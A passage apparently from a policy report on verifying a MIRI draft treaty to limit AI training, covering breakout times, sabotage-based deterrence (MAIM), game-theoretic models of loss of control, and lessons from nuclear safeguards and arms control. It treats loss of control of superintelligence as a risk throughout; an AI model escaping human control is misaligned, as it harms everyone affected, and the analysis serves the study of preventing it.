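A secret breakout would use fewer chips and take longer, but detecting it could take up much of the extra time. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would need 293 days to finish the run. If 200 insiders were as likely to report it as in the earlier example, the chance of a report before the run ended would be 55%. If governments needed 60 days to confirm the report and respond, the chance of a report early enough to help would be 47%.

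These calculations cover a single successful run. A real project would also lose time to crashes, failed experiments and post-training. But a state could prepare its code and data before expelling anyone, or start from an existing model. Better training methods would shorten the breakout further. The last column of the table assumes that the compute requirement falls threefold a year for two years.

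| H100-equivalents | Time for 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Time after two years of better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.9 days | 8 hours |
| 1 million | 29 days | 3.3 days |
| 100,000 | 9.6 months | 33 days |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 11 months |

### What it costs to gain more time

Cutting a country's chips by nine-tenths makes its breakout take ten times as long, but it also removes nine-tenths of the capacity for permitted AI, such as chatbots and medical software. The cuts would have to be deep because, based on Epoch AI's estimates of where the world's chips are, breakout would take the United States about two days and China about two weeks if each could use all its chips on one run. Neither could quickly link so many scattered sites, but China would still have reason to demand much larger cuts from the United States than it offered to make.

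The draft's yearly production caps would cost less and leave room for replacements and modest growth. Manufacturers would still lose sales, and customers would pay more for AI services. A cap would not affect chips that already exist, but it would prevent breakout time from shrinking as stocks grew. Without one, doubling the million chips in the example would cut breakout time from 29 days to less than 15.

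Governments could also destroy the chips and dismantle the factories. Scher and colleagues think a state might then need a decade or more to build new ones, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They reject the idea because the world would lose the AI services that run on those chips, and because they expect strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to be enough. Keeping the chips and factories would look much worse if governments needed months to agree on a response.

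Other measures would speed up the response rather than slow the breakout. If the seized chips needed a new licence every week, the run would stop about a quarter of the way through, unless the state's engineers had found a way around the control. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and putting data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the equipment. A government that accepted either measure would have to trust that nobody would use it in an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan.

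### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States might also deter one another without a treaty or a council. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals would preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

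Rivals would start with limited measures and escalate only if those failed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of MIRI, describes an escalation from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might persuade governments to restrain their own companies. Barnett and Scher think such a standoff may happen by default.

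MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests, because it involves attacking a rival's project before it is finished, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this reverses the Cold War logic that peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the nuclear comparison was only a teaching aid. They expect states to fear and sabotage one another's projects anyway, and want states to agree on warnings, inspections and steps of escalation to make that less chaotic. They see MAIM as an arrangement that would last some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

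MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists the conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to reach its goal without crossing a red line that both sides understand and the rival can monitor. The rival must be able and willing to respond, and the state's leaders must weigh consequences and judge that the threatened harm outweighs the gain. Critics doubt that MAIM meets most of these conditions.

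**Red lines.** Hendrycks's example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that a state could approach this gradually, so that its rival never has a clear moment to act, and that the final stage might be too fast for anyone to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. The United States has never defined exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. That example involves a single obvious event, such as a national blackout, whereas METR's findings suggest that AI is taking over research gradually.

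A state cannot respond to progress it doesn't see, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge in their MAIM proposal. They suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

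**A credible response.** Soon after the plan appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, criticised it in the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later summarised their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that either country's intelligence would be too uncertain to justify a war. In his summary, each country would watch the other with growing suspicion, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, that AI companies have weak security, and that the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. They argue that the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the AI race, which would exist without MAIM.

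Partial sabotage would gain little time. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Disabling 11% of the million chips in the example would lengthen the breakout from 29 days to 33. The attacker would have to disable 92% of them to lengthen it to a year. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping them.

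Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state that has fallen behind may have better options than an attack. It could steal the leader's model weights, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep its deterrent.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These numbers are one analyst's guesses, and the steps influence one another, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

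MIRI would move the red lines much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, and its draft does this by limiting clusters and training. A cluster of 20 undeclared H100s is easier to define than an intelligence recursion, but it is a much weaker reason to bomb another country.

### When the threat of punishment is not enough

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that other states will stop its project. Let *C* be the punishment it would then suffer, beyond losing the project, and *G* what it would gain from success, compared with obeying the agreement. A government that weighs expected costs and gains will obey if

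*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.

If the gain is ten times the punishment, other states need more than a 91% chance of stopping the project. If it is a hundred times the punishment, they need more than 99%.

Sabotaging the project does not add to *C*. Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it may as well try to break the treaty. To make *C* large, rivals would have to threaten something beyond the project, such as the violator's economy or armed forces. MIRI considers such threats far more likely to get out of control.

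The condition fails for a government that believes it would win outright. It expects to finish before anyone can stop it, so its estimate of *p* is close to zero and the threatened punishment hardly deters it. It also expects an enormous gain *G*, perhaps permanent military dominance. Mazarr notes that a successful violator might even be able to prevent any later attack. If the government suspects that a rival is cheating too, obeying the agreement looks like accepting defeat, which makes *G* even larger.

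The calculation changes if leaders think the system might escape their control. Let *q* be the probability that they keep control, and *L* the loss if they don't. The expected gain from finishing the project is then

*q* × *G* − (1 − *q*) × *L*.

If *G* and *L* are equally large, the expected gain is negative whenever *q* is below one half, and the government has reason to stop even without threats. Persuading leaders that control is unlikely may therefore deter them more than any sanction. Threats are needed mainly for governments that remain unconvinced, which are also the ones that expect the largest gains.

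Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence is useful even against a government determined to continue. Such a government would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This seems right, but a delay is worth much more if other states have planned how to use it.

Some RAND researchers prefer to make a surprise victory less plausible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage drives the dangerous race, and they would make the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack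 each other's AI projects, and he would protect data centres by hardening, hiding and dispersing them. The MIRI draft forbids hidden and dispersed data centres, so governments would have to choose between making their chips hard to attack and making them easy to inspect.

### Small violators and great powers

The draft's procedure is much stronger against a small country. Suppose the warehouse with the chillers contains 10,000 H100s and belongs to a state with no chip factories. The state would need about eight years to complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, so other governments would have time to investigate, cut off its supply of chips and impose sanctions. The United States and China would both want to stop it, so the consensus rule would not prevent action. A limited strike, like those Israel and the United States carried out on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, would also be feasible.

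That changes if the small state is an ally that one of the two powers wants to protect. Enforcement also gets harder over time. If methods improved as in the table, the eight years would shrink to 11 months within two years.

Nearly every step is weaker against the United States or China. Either could veto the inspection, the finding and the penalties. Either might be able to seize a million chips or more. Sanctions on so large an economy would also hurt the countries that imposed them, and an attack on either country would risk nuclear war. Delaney thinks China might hold back, especially from strikes on American soil, for fear of fierce retaliation.

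The treaty's register of data centres would also give an attacker a list of targets. This would make the threat of force more credible, but would give armies a strong reason to resist declaring their sites. Delaney suggests that governments favouring deterrence should build data centres in remote places, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Scher and colleagues considered a similar rule but left it out, partly because so many data centres are already near cities.

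A nuclear power outside the Council could also attempt enforcement on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An agreement that satisfied the United States and China would remove that danger only if Russia could also see that both were complying.

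## Comparison with nuclear safeguards

The MIRI draft would have international inspectors monitor AI chips much as they have monitored uranium and plutonium since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the nuclear inspections under a system known as safeguards. This system supports the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise never to make any.

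### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards track uranium and plutonium because they are the hardest parts of a nuclear weapon to get. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that designing and assembling the bomb is comparatively simple. The two materials are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

Each state declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in them. Inspectors check that the accounts balance:

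unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Nuclear material accounts rarely balance exactly, because every measurement has some error. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, as much as 80 kg could be missing without the accounts showing it. At a large data centre, a small percentage error in compute accounting could likewise hide a large amount of computation.

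Inspectors therefore collect other evidence. Tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last count, and cameras record activity in storage areas. Inspectors compare buildings with their declared floor plans and send samples of material to laboratories. They measure many containers roughly to detect a large theft from a few of them, and measure a random sample precisely to detect small thefts from many.

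Nuclear inspectors work with a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material a state would need to make one bomb. They also have a timeliness goal, the time within which they should discover that this amount has gone missing. For uranium, the significant quantity usually includes only U-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of U-235 in the uranium.

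| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month, or 3 months in used reactor fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of U-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

The 80 kg of plutonium in the example is ten significant quantities. Critics cited by Baker think the official figures for a significant quantity are two to eight times too high, and that modern plants can enrich uranium faster than the timeliness goals allow for. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion.

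The IAEA's safeguards system is small for what it covers. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It had about 280 inspectors in 2021, and Baker puts its 2022 verification budget at roughly $150 million, enough to buy about 4,800 H100 chips at 2025 prices.

### The Additional Protocol

The standard agreement between a state and the IAEA, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, gives inspectors good access to declared facilities but very little elsewhere. States may also join the Additional Protocol, which widens this access and requires them to report on uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and workshops that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to visit any other location in the country to wipe surfaces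 for traces of nuclear material, although the state may offer an alternative if it cannot let them in.

According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements and 144 had Additional Protocols by June 2025. A state must have both before the agency will consider declaring that it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities there. According to a European Union statement to the IAEA's board, the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63. Inspectors take years to reach it, even with the right to visit almost anywhere.

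Baker finds that the IAEA learns about suspicious sites mainly from national intelligence agencies, which share information when they choose to. The MIRI draft's technical body would also need such tips.

### Iraq, South Africa, North Korea and Iran

No state is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it was a non-nuclear member of the NPT. Baker also finds no attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. But seven members pursued nuclear weapons, and the most advanced programmes relied on secret facilities. Violators of an AI treaty would likely also use secret facilities if inspectors monitored declared data centres well.

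IAEA inspectors failed to detect how close Iraq came to building a nuclear bomb before 1991, although some of the work took place in buildings next to ones they visited. The world learned how far Iraq had got only after a US-led coalition defeated it in the Gulf War. The negotiators who designed safeguards around 1970 had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and that most countries could not build a complete set of them. The IAEA also had powers it was not using, such as taking environmental samples.

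Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, but each state has to ratify it separately. Almost three decades after the IAEA approved the model text, 47 states with safeguards agreements still had no protocol in force. This supports the provision in the MIRI draft that lets a small council revise the rules without a new round of ratification.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs while outside the NPT, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty did not apply to the programme, so inspectors had no general right to search for it. The programme ended because the government changed its policy. Afterwards the government helped the IAEA work out how much enriched uranium it had produced and compare that amount with what remained. Inspectors could count surrendered AI chips similarly, but they could not account for a prohibited model this way, because other copies of its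 weights might survive.

The response to North Korea's undeclared plutonium failed. The first inspections, in 1992, found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. After a decade of diplomacy, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, by a procedure that Baker considers questionable, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to North Korea among the agency's priorities.

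**In Iran, all three failed at different times.** Inspectors missed Iran's secret facilities when they had only a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Detection improved when Iran began to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. Baker describes how inspectors sampled three suspected sites, at least some of them reported by other states, and found man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

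The IAEA's board took almost 15 months to report Iran to the UN Security Council after finding, on 12 June 2025, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The agency's statute obliges the board to report such a finding, but the board repeatedly delayed to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. The board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. This was its first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to ABC News's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Security Council unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the report and both have vetoes.

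Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the non-compliance finding, and the United States joined on 22 June 2025. Both began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The strikes also ended most inspections, because the IAEA withdrew its staff for safety and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A new agreement on access lasted only ten weeks.

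When the first attack began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). This stock contains at most 265 kg of U-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. The agency does not know where the stock is now. The IAEA (2025) had reminded Iran that the timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month. By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to check the stock for 17 months.

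Murphy reports that in the latest quarter the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing started, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says it would accept inspections as part of a wider diplomatic deal, but its parliament has debated leaving the NPT, as Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, a lawmaker said that withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leaders, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

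The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but left other states knowing less about the uranium it already had. Similarly, a strike on a data centre under the MIRI draft's Protective Actions would destroy chips, but the attacker might not know whether someone had already taken the model weights out of the building, and the owner would have little reason to let inspectors in to check.

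### What the bilateral treaties add

IAEA safeguards do not limit the arsenals of the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. Those states have voluntarily accepted inspections at some of their civilian plants. For an AI treaty, the United States and China would be the most important countries to inspect, so the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are in some ways a closer precedent.

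The first US-Soviet agreements to limit strategic arms, signed in 1972, relied on satellites and other national technical means because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 also allowed inspectors on site. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left through its gates without entering the factory, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. A data centre would be harder to monitor this way because a trained model fits on a pocket-sized drive.

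START I and its successor New START extended inspections to long-range weapons. Each side told the other where its missiles and bombers were, and could make a limited number of visits a year to check. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Hashes and trusted clusters are similarly meant to let inspectors check AI work without seeing sensitive details.

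These treaties also made allowances that would be too risky in an AI treaty. START I let either side suspend nearly all verification in a crisis so that it could disperse its forces. With even a week free of AI inspections, a large data centre would have time for several prohibited training runs.

Baker finds only one allegation of serious secret cheating under the INF Treaty, START I and New START. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Detection seems to have worked, but it led to the end of the agreement instead of a return to compliance. START I expired in 2009. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty's only permitted extension ran out in February 2026, so none of the three is in force.

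Treaties against nuclear testing have the best detection record. States built a network of about 300 sensor stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and it detected all six of North Korea's tests even though the treaty has never entered into force. The network can detect explosions because they shake the ground thousands of kilometres away, whereas an AI training run produces no comparable signal.

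### Who does the inspecting

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements, which two teams used in April 2026 to draw lessons for AI. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues counted 99 compliance mechanisms in 31 agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reported the same 99 mechanisms, but in 33 treaties.

| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
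|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| An international body | 5% | 47% |

International bodies run 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, although they run only 21% of all mechanisms. Their inspectors tend to get access to whole areas, while states inspecting each other look more closely at particular items, such as missiles. International bodies also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states do.

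The two teams draw different conclusions from this. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee AI laboratories, and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will not be enough and propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when the data looked wrong. The MIRI draft combines both approaches, with an international technical body alongside separate American and Chinese verification.

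The database records the mechanisms that negotiators wrote into agreements and counts each one equally, whether it caught a violator or was never used. The figures are therefore better evidence of what states have been willing to accept than of what would detect a hidden data centre.

### Point by point

| Feature | Nuclear weapons and materials | AI chips and models |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signature | Radiation, and particles that cling to surfaces | Heat and power use at large sites; small sites look ordinary |
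| Ease of copying | None: each kilogram needs mining and processing | Chips are hard to make, but anyone can copy weights in minutes |
| Civilian uses | Power, medicine and research, mostly with material unsuited to bombs | Almost every industry, on the same chips that could train a prohibited model |
| Number of sites | About 1,300 | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, plus smaller clusters |
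| Rate of technical change | Slow: physics sets the minimum material for a bomb | Fast: compute requirements may fall threefold a year or more |
| Private ownership | Limited, under close state licensing | Extensive: companies own most AI chips |
| Warning time | Detection goals of one month to one year | About a day for 10,000 H100s to break the MIRI draft's limit; longer for a much larger run |
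| Tolerance for failure | The NPT continues although four states outside it have nuclear weapons | A single uncontrolled superintelligence might be irreversible |

AI chips are easier to control than nuclear material in some ways that the table does not show. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, whereas uranium is mined on several continents. Chips also become outdated within years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for decades. If governments could keep new chips inside the regime, any hidden chips would lose much of their value unless better training methods made up for their age.

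Inspecting AI would also require unusual skills. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few companies compete to hire nuclear inspectors, but an AI agency would be recruiting people whom the companies it inspected also wanted to employ. The procedures of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention largely still work, but an AI agency's procedures would become outdated quickly because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

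The difference in tolerance for failure changes how good detection has to be. Suppose that seven states tried to violate an AI treaty, as many as Baker counts pursuing nuclear weapons inside the NPT, and that inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each one. If the cases were independent,

chance of catching all seven = 0.9<sup>7</sup> ≈ 48%.

If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching each one, they would have a 70% chance of catching all seven. To have a 90% chance of catching all seven, they would need a 98.5% chance of catching each, which is higher than the IAEA's goal for its most sensitive material. Detection alone would still not be enough, as North Korea showed.

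Nuclear safeguards can tolerate a lower chance of detecting violations than an AI treaty can, because a new nuclear state is dangerous but other states can deter it. The outcome of an undetected AI treaty violation depends on what the violator builds. The treaty could survive many small breaches of the training limit in the MIRI draft, but fewer as training methods improve.

### Baker's qualified optimism

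Baker studied rules on training runs that use very large numbers of specialised chips, with chips recording evidence about their own use. The study asks whether each likely obstacle is worse than one that a successful nuclear treaty has already overcome, and examines three:

- **Secrecy.** Governments would have to disclose where their data centres are. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.
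- **Cost.** If the rules cover only large-scale AI development in data centres, inspections would cost less than nuclear safeguards or about the same.
- **Law and custom.** States once regarded short-notice inspections as an unacceptable violation of sovereignty, but later agreed to them.

Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties would be manageable if governments prepare. Engineers need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments need to set up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly. Nuclear safeguards grew this way, covering research reactors at first, then all declared facilities, and eventually undeclared ones.

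Neither preparation was complete by late 2026. Most of the controls that Baker's approach needs existed only as designs or partial prototypes. The cost estimate also assumes that people can't use consumer chips to evade the rules, which becomes less likely as compute requirements fall. Baker's conclusion therefore applies much better to a treaty covering clusters of thousands of chips than to the MIRI draft's limit of 16.

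### Daley's three warnings

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is less optimistic because the obstacles can make one another worse. The article considers a milder bargain than the MIRI draft. Under it, the United States and China could continue developing AI but would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. Daley draws three warnings from the history of arms control.

The evidence inspectors need can also reveal secrets they should not have. Satellites can count missile silos, which are easy to tell apart from civilian buildings. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking what it makes may learn a company's methods. Data centres fall between these cases because they are large and visible, but the same one may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

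The second warning is that better monitoring can also make spying easier. Reports that each reveal almost nothing could together show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. The inspected state also has to consider what might be inferred with future AI from records stored today.

Finally, governments decide for political reasons how much uncertainty they will accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither side derived its number from seismology. Instead of a full ban, the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. According to Baker, New START later required the United States and Russia to share missile test data because some American senators wanted it, although the treaty's chief US negotiator thought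 inspectors no longer needed the data.

These problems reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley would slow this cycle by designing monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information, and by having both countries test them together before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring, but it took them two decades.

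### Where the studies disagree

Baker and Daley agree that large training runs are physically visible and that protecting secrets is essential. Baker thinks a secure and private way to inspect chips would largely answer the secrecy objection, but Daley expects some information to leak however good the method is. Daley also thinks better monitoring can make agreement harder.

The nuclear record gives each of them some support. American and Soviet inspections became more intrusive between 1972 and 1991, which the loop alone would not predict. A 1998 IAEA history quoted by Baker reported no substantiated case of anyone leaking confidential safeguards information. But the United States and the Soviet Union could accept intrusive inspections partly because each expected to keep enough weapons to deter the other. Daley points out that an AI race might offer one country a lasting monopoly, and the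 leader would then have little reason to warn others of its progress.

Baker also compares the obstacles one at a time, but tasks that were manageable separately may not be manageable together. The IAEA accounts for civilian material in many countries, and New START covered military weapons in two. An AI treaty would have to cover civilian and military sites in one system, with companies owning much of the equipment.

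### More intrusion, or faster and wider coverage?

Much of what an AI treaty needs has a nuclear precedent. Inspectors under the Additional Protocol can ask to visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice, the same period as in the MIRI draft. They can also interview people who work in a country's nuclear programme and ask about research that uses no nuclear material. The only new demands would be that AI inspectors use similar powers at many more sites and notice a violation in days instead of months.

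AI inspections would be more intrusive than nuclear inspections in two respects. An inspector can measure the U-235 content of enriched uranium without knowing what its owner intended, but examining a chip doesn't show what it was used for, so inspectors would need evidence about the work it did. They would also need this evidence from military data centres in the United States and China, continuously and not just on a few visits a year. No nuclear treaty has given inspectors that much access to a great power's current military activities.

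How far governments would have to go beyond nuclear safeguards depends on the compute limit they choose. If a violation required 100,000 H100s for several months, inspectors could concentrate on a few large sites, and faster nuclear-style inspections might be enough. If the limit were 16 chips, inspectors would need to watch ordinary server rooms as closely as the IAEA watches enrichment plants.

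## Whether states would join and how long the agreement could last

A government deciding whether to join an AI treaty would weigh the benefits of building superintelligence first against the risk of losing control of it. It would also consider whether its rivals would keep their promises.

### When restraint is stable

Suppose that two states, A and B, can each race or restrain. A controlled superintelligence is worth 10 to the state that builds it and costs the other state 10. An uncontrolled one costs each of them 100. If both race, they are equally likely to finish first. If both restrain, nothing changes, which counts as 0. These numbers are only illustrative. If *x* is the chance that the system escapes control, the average results are:

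- racing alone: 10(1 − *x*) − 100*x*
- restraining while the other races: −10(1 − *x*) − 100*x*
- racing when the other also races: −100*x*.

| What the states do | Result for A and B if *x* is 5% | Result for A and B if *x* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A races, B restrains | 4.5 and −14.5 | −12 and −28 |
| Both race | −5 and −5 | −20 and −20 |

If the danger is 5%, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with −5, although both could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is 20%, racing alone brings a loss, so neither state gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. But a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, because −20 is better than −28. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects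 the other to do. Racing alone stops being worthwhile when the danger reaches 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Let *t* be the probability that the rival is restraining. Restraint is the better choice when

*t* > 10(1 − *x*) / 100*x*.

A government that puts the danger at 50% needs to be only 10% confident that its rival will restrain itself in order to do the same. At 20% it needs 40% confidence, and at 10%, the figure on which Scher and colleagues base their case, it needs 90%. Shlomit Wagman, a former financial crime regulator, likewise argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that a state will restrain itself only if it is confident enough that its rival is restrained too. Wagman adds that verification doesn't have to be perfect, as long as cheating is likely enough to be noticed and has consequences serious enough to deter it.

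If a government puts the danger below 9%, no amount of confidence is enough to make it obey, and the treaty has to rely on catching and punishing cheats. If a state caught in time loses the project and incurs a penalty of 5, a government that puts the danger at 5% will obey when its chance of being caught is above 47%. A government that sees no danger will obey only when that chance is above 67%.

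The leading state has less reason to join. If A would win four races out of five, it prefers a race to mutual restraint whenever it puts the chance of losing control below about 6%, while B would much rather have the treaty. The two governments could therefore disagree about signing even if they agreed on the danger. However, the model assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If competition made both states hurry, and this raised the chance of losing control from 20% to more than 28%, a state would do better to restrain itself even if its rival was certain to race.

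### What other states would gain

Most countries have no prospect of building superintelligence first, so they would give up less by joining than the countries that do. The MIRI draft would also penalize states that stay out. They would lose access to new chips and would not be allowed to own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanctioning states that still refuse to join. Executive Council members would fund the treaty body's regular budget, so a small state could join without contributing to it.

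These inducements work best on countries that import their chips. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries with large economies or armed forces, to join only if the agreement suits their own interests. The agreement's council could invite these countries to its debates and share sensitive information with them, but they would have no vote unless it made them members. A government might want more than this before accepting inspections under rules set by the United States and China.

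Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China regards it as part of its own territory and is unlikely to let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues propose following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and admit inspectors.

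The draft would need an explicit exception to allow this, because it denies non-parties the ability to make AI chips. Taiwan would also have to accept considerable Chinese influence over its most important industry, because China could veto decisions of the body that tracked Taiwan's chips and Taiwan would have no vote. If China tried to take the island by force, the agreement would probably lose both its main point of control over new chips and the cooperation of its two leading members.

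### Diplomacy between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue it as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Berkowitz notes that the governments did not make clear which incidents would call for a warning.

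The next exchange was due by November. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Afterward, he reported that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions "other safeguards" but no inspections or limits on training, chips or capability. The agreement seems to extend one from 2024, in which the two countries affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), from a financial news aggregator, goes further than Bessent did, and also reports that the presidents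 discussed superintelligence without defining it.

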